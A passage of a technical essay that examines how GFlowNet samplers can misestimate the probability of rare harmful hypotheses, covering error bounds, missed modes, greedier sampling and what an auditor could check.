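With an error of 1% and a maximum cost of one million, the second term is 10,000. If costs have no maximum, the second term has no limit. A 1% error also means that a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the exact posterior could happen 1% of the time, and a safer prior wouldn't reduce that 1%.

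A GFlowNet has no error if its flows balance exactly. Bengio and colleagues proved that training achieves this if it reaches the lowest possible loss, the network can represent the correct flows, and the training examples cover every route the correct sampler could take.

The network can fail the second condition. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) shows that common graph networks can't distinguish certain steps in building a graph, so they divide the flow equally between them. In one test, two graphs should have had probabilities of 10% and 90%, but the sampler gave each 50% however long it trained. If the rarer graph were harmful, its probability would be five times too high. Modifying the network to also take as input the graphs each step would produce solved the problem.

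Training also stops before the loss reaches zero. One common loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the sampler's flow along a route and the flow that the reward requires. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if this loss is at most $c^2$ on every route, the total variation distance is at most $1 - e^{-2c}$.

The same condition caps the density ratio. The sampler's flow along any route is at most $e^c$ times the required flow, and its estimate of $Z$ is at least $e^{-c}$ times the true value. Dividing one by the other gives

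$$S(h) \le e^{2c}\,P(h \mid D), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_S[c] \le \frac{e^{2c}}{q^*}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c],$$

where the $c$ in the exponent is the loss limit and the $c$ in brackets is the cost. For a loss limit of $c = 1$, the bound on total variation is a useless 86%, but the cost factor grows only 7.4-fold.

Nobody can check every route in a large space. Lei and colleagues therefore offer a test that uses $m$ routes drawn from the target and $n$ drawn from the sampler. If the loss is at most $c^2$ on all of them, then with confidence $1 - 2\alpha$ the total variation distance is at most

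$$e^{2c} - 1 + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{m} + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

With a thousand routes of each kind and 95% confidence, the last two terms add up to 0.74%. That is good enough for most purposes, but if the maximum cost is one million, it allows an extra cost of 7,400. The test also needs exact draws from the target, but the sampler was trained because such draws were unavailable. For an RNA-design task, Lei and colleagues replaced the target with the 10,000 highest-reward sequences found so far, so the certificate covered only those sequences.

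Developers usually see the average loss instead of the maximum. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound for this case. For the route-based loss, the KL divergences in both directions add up to at most

$$2\sqrt{2\kappa\mathcal{L}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is half the average squared log ratio. The coverage factor $\kappa$ is large if training rarely visits the routes on which the sampler is wrong. If training never visits some of those routes, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. With $\mathcal{L} = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.03 nats if $\kappa = 1$ and 2.8 nats if $\kappa = 10{,}000$. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute where the errors are in practice.

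The original GFlowNet loss is also deliberately less sensitive to small flows. Bengio and colleagues added a small constant inside the logarithms because they wanted to find the highest rewards and cared more about errors on large flows. Suppose that constant is $10^{-6}$, and a harmful hypothesis gets a flow of $10^{-7}$ when it should get $10^{-9}$. Its probability is about a hundred times too high, but the squared error is only 0.009, compared with 21 without the constant. They set the constant close to the smallest reward, which limits the problem for molecules. The prior probabilities of theories may differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so a constant that small may not be practical for them.

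### Missed hypotheses

GFlowNet training tends to neglect high-reward regions, or modes, that are hard to reach. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing loop in which the sampler finds the easy modes first, collects most of its data there and improves there, so it visits them even more. It visits the hard modes so rarely that they hardly affect training. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that the measured loss can look converged while the flows towards undiscovered modes are badly wrong.

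Missing a harmless hypothesis makes the others more probable. If a sampler misses eight of the ten well-fitting hypotheses in the thousand-hypothesis example but finds the harmful one, the harmful one's probability rises from 8.3% to about 25%. This also weakens Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' argument for the Scientist AI, because that argument relies on the system keeping every explanation that fits.

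A network can sometimes predict where unvisited modes are from the ones it has visited. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, warn that training would be intractable if the modes had no structure to generalize from. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (2025) finds that generalization gets worse as the space grows.

Lei and colleagues measured accuracy on a four-dimensional grid of about a million cells, with high rewards in sixteen corners. Their error measure was twice the total variation distance, which has a maximum of 2. Two standard training methods scored 1.875, the score of a sampler that finds only one of the sixteen corners and makes everything in it sixteen times too probable. The best method scored 0.66. By a rough calculation from their reward formula, even an exact sampler would have scored about 0.6, because they used only 100,000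 draws to measure a million cells. The best samplers may therefore be quite accurate, but this measurement is far too coarse to confirm an error below 1%.

Younis and colleagues trained 64 networks in parallel on a plant-breeding problem with 1,024 optimal genotypes. Networks that shared their gradients found 20% of the optima during training, and independent networks found 31%. A new method that assigns each network its own region and passes samples between networks found 39%. The space contains only about a million genotypes and training used 262 million draws, so uniform random guessing would have visited each genotype about 250 times. But the optima don't all have the same reward, so even an exact sampler would visit some less often than others.

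In another test, a mixture of four of their networks covered 1,024 modes almost evenly and had a KL divergence of 0.00015 from the target. This is a very good result, but a divergence of that size still allows a one-in-a-billion event to reach a probability of 17 in a million.

### Making a sampler greedier

Exact sampling can frustrate someone who wants the best objects. *QGFN* (2024) gives the example of a million molecules with a reward of 0.9 and a dozen with a reward of 1. An exact sampler draws one of the dozen about once in 75,000 attempts, so practitioners have a good reason to make the sampler greedier.

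The usual method is to train on the reward raised to a power well above 1. For a posterior, the reward is prior times likelihood, so this sharpens both, whereas tempering changes only the power of the likelihood. Lei and colleagues used a power of 20 in their RNA task, which turns a 10% advantage in reward into a 6.7-fold advantage in probability. If the harmful hypothesis in the thousand-hypothesis example had a likelihood of 0.55 and its nine rivals 0.5, a power of 20 would raise its probability from 9% to 43%.

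*QGFN* adds a second network that estimates the expected final reward after each possible step. One version takes the step with the highest estimate with probability $p$ and otherwise follows the original sampler. A second discards the lowest-ranked fraction $p$ of the steps, and a third discards every step whose estimate is below $p$ times the highest. On a molecule-design task, these rules raised the average reward from 0.72–0.78 to 0.95–0.97, with little or no loss of diversity.

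The rules that discard steps resemble a quantilizer applied at every step, so they have the problem shown in Taylor's two-game example. If a rule discards half the probability at each step, the density ratio can double each time and reach about a million after twenty steps. Users can also change $p$ after training, so a safety test at one setting does not cover the others.

### What an auditor could check

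An auditor can estimate $1/q^*$ from the evidence $Z$ and the largest likelihood $L_{\max}$. *GFlowNet Foundations* notes that a trained model provides an estimate of $Z$. If the model has missed hypotheses, this estimate will tend to be too low, which overstates $1/q^*$. Underestimating $L_{\max}$ understates it, so the auditor should search for the best-fitting hypothesis separately. She also needs a record of how many candidates the system scored and over how many rounds, because selection multiplies the factor.

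For a known harmful hypothesis, she can estimate the density ratio without waiting for the sampler to draw it. da Silva and colleagues use the identity

$$S(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_B(\cdot \mid h)}\!\left[\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_B(\tau \mid h)}\right].$$

Here $P_F(\tau)$ is the probability that the sampler follows route $\tau$, and $P_B(\tau \mid h)$ is a distribution over the routes that end at $h$. The auditor draws routes backwards from the harmful hypothesis $h$ and averages the ratio $P_F(\tau)/P_B(\tau \mid h)$ to estimate the probability that the sampler outputs $h$. If only one route leads to $h$, a single calculation gives this probability exactly.

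Suppose a harmful theory has a prior of $10^{-12}$ and the sampler gives it probability $10^{-7}$, so the density ratio is 100,000. If $L(h)/Z$ is 1,000, the data account for a factor of 1,000 and the sampler's error accounts for the remaining factor of 100. An auditor can do this calculation only for harmful theories they can name, whereas Taylor's constraint also covers those that nobody has thought of.

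To check overall accuracy, da Silva and colleagues compare the sampler's relative probabilities with the relative rewards within small batches of objects, which cancels $Z$. On two tasks, this measure had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with the true total variation distance and was up to a thousand times faster to compute. Because the measure is an average, someone concerned about rare harms would have to include harmful examples in the batches on purpose.

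Some popular measures are misleading. One "accuracy" score divides the average reward of the samples by the average an exact sampler would get, and caps the result at 100%. Da Silva and colleagues trained two kinds of sampler that provably target the wrong distribution, and both scored 100% on every task tested. A sampler with a correct training objective scored between 81% and 97%. A greedier sampler also tends to score higher, even as it moves further from the posterior.
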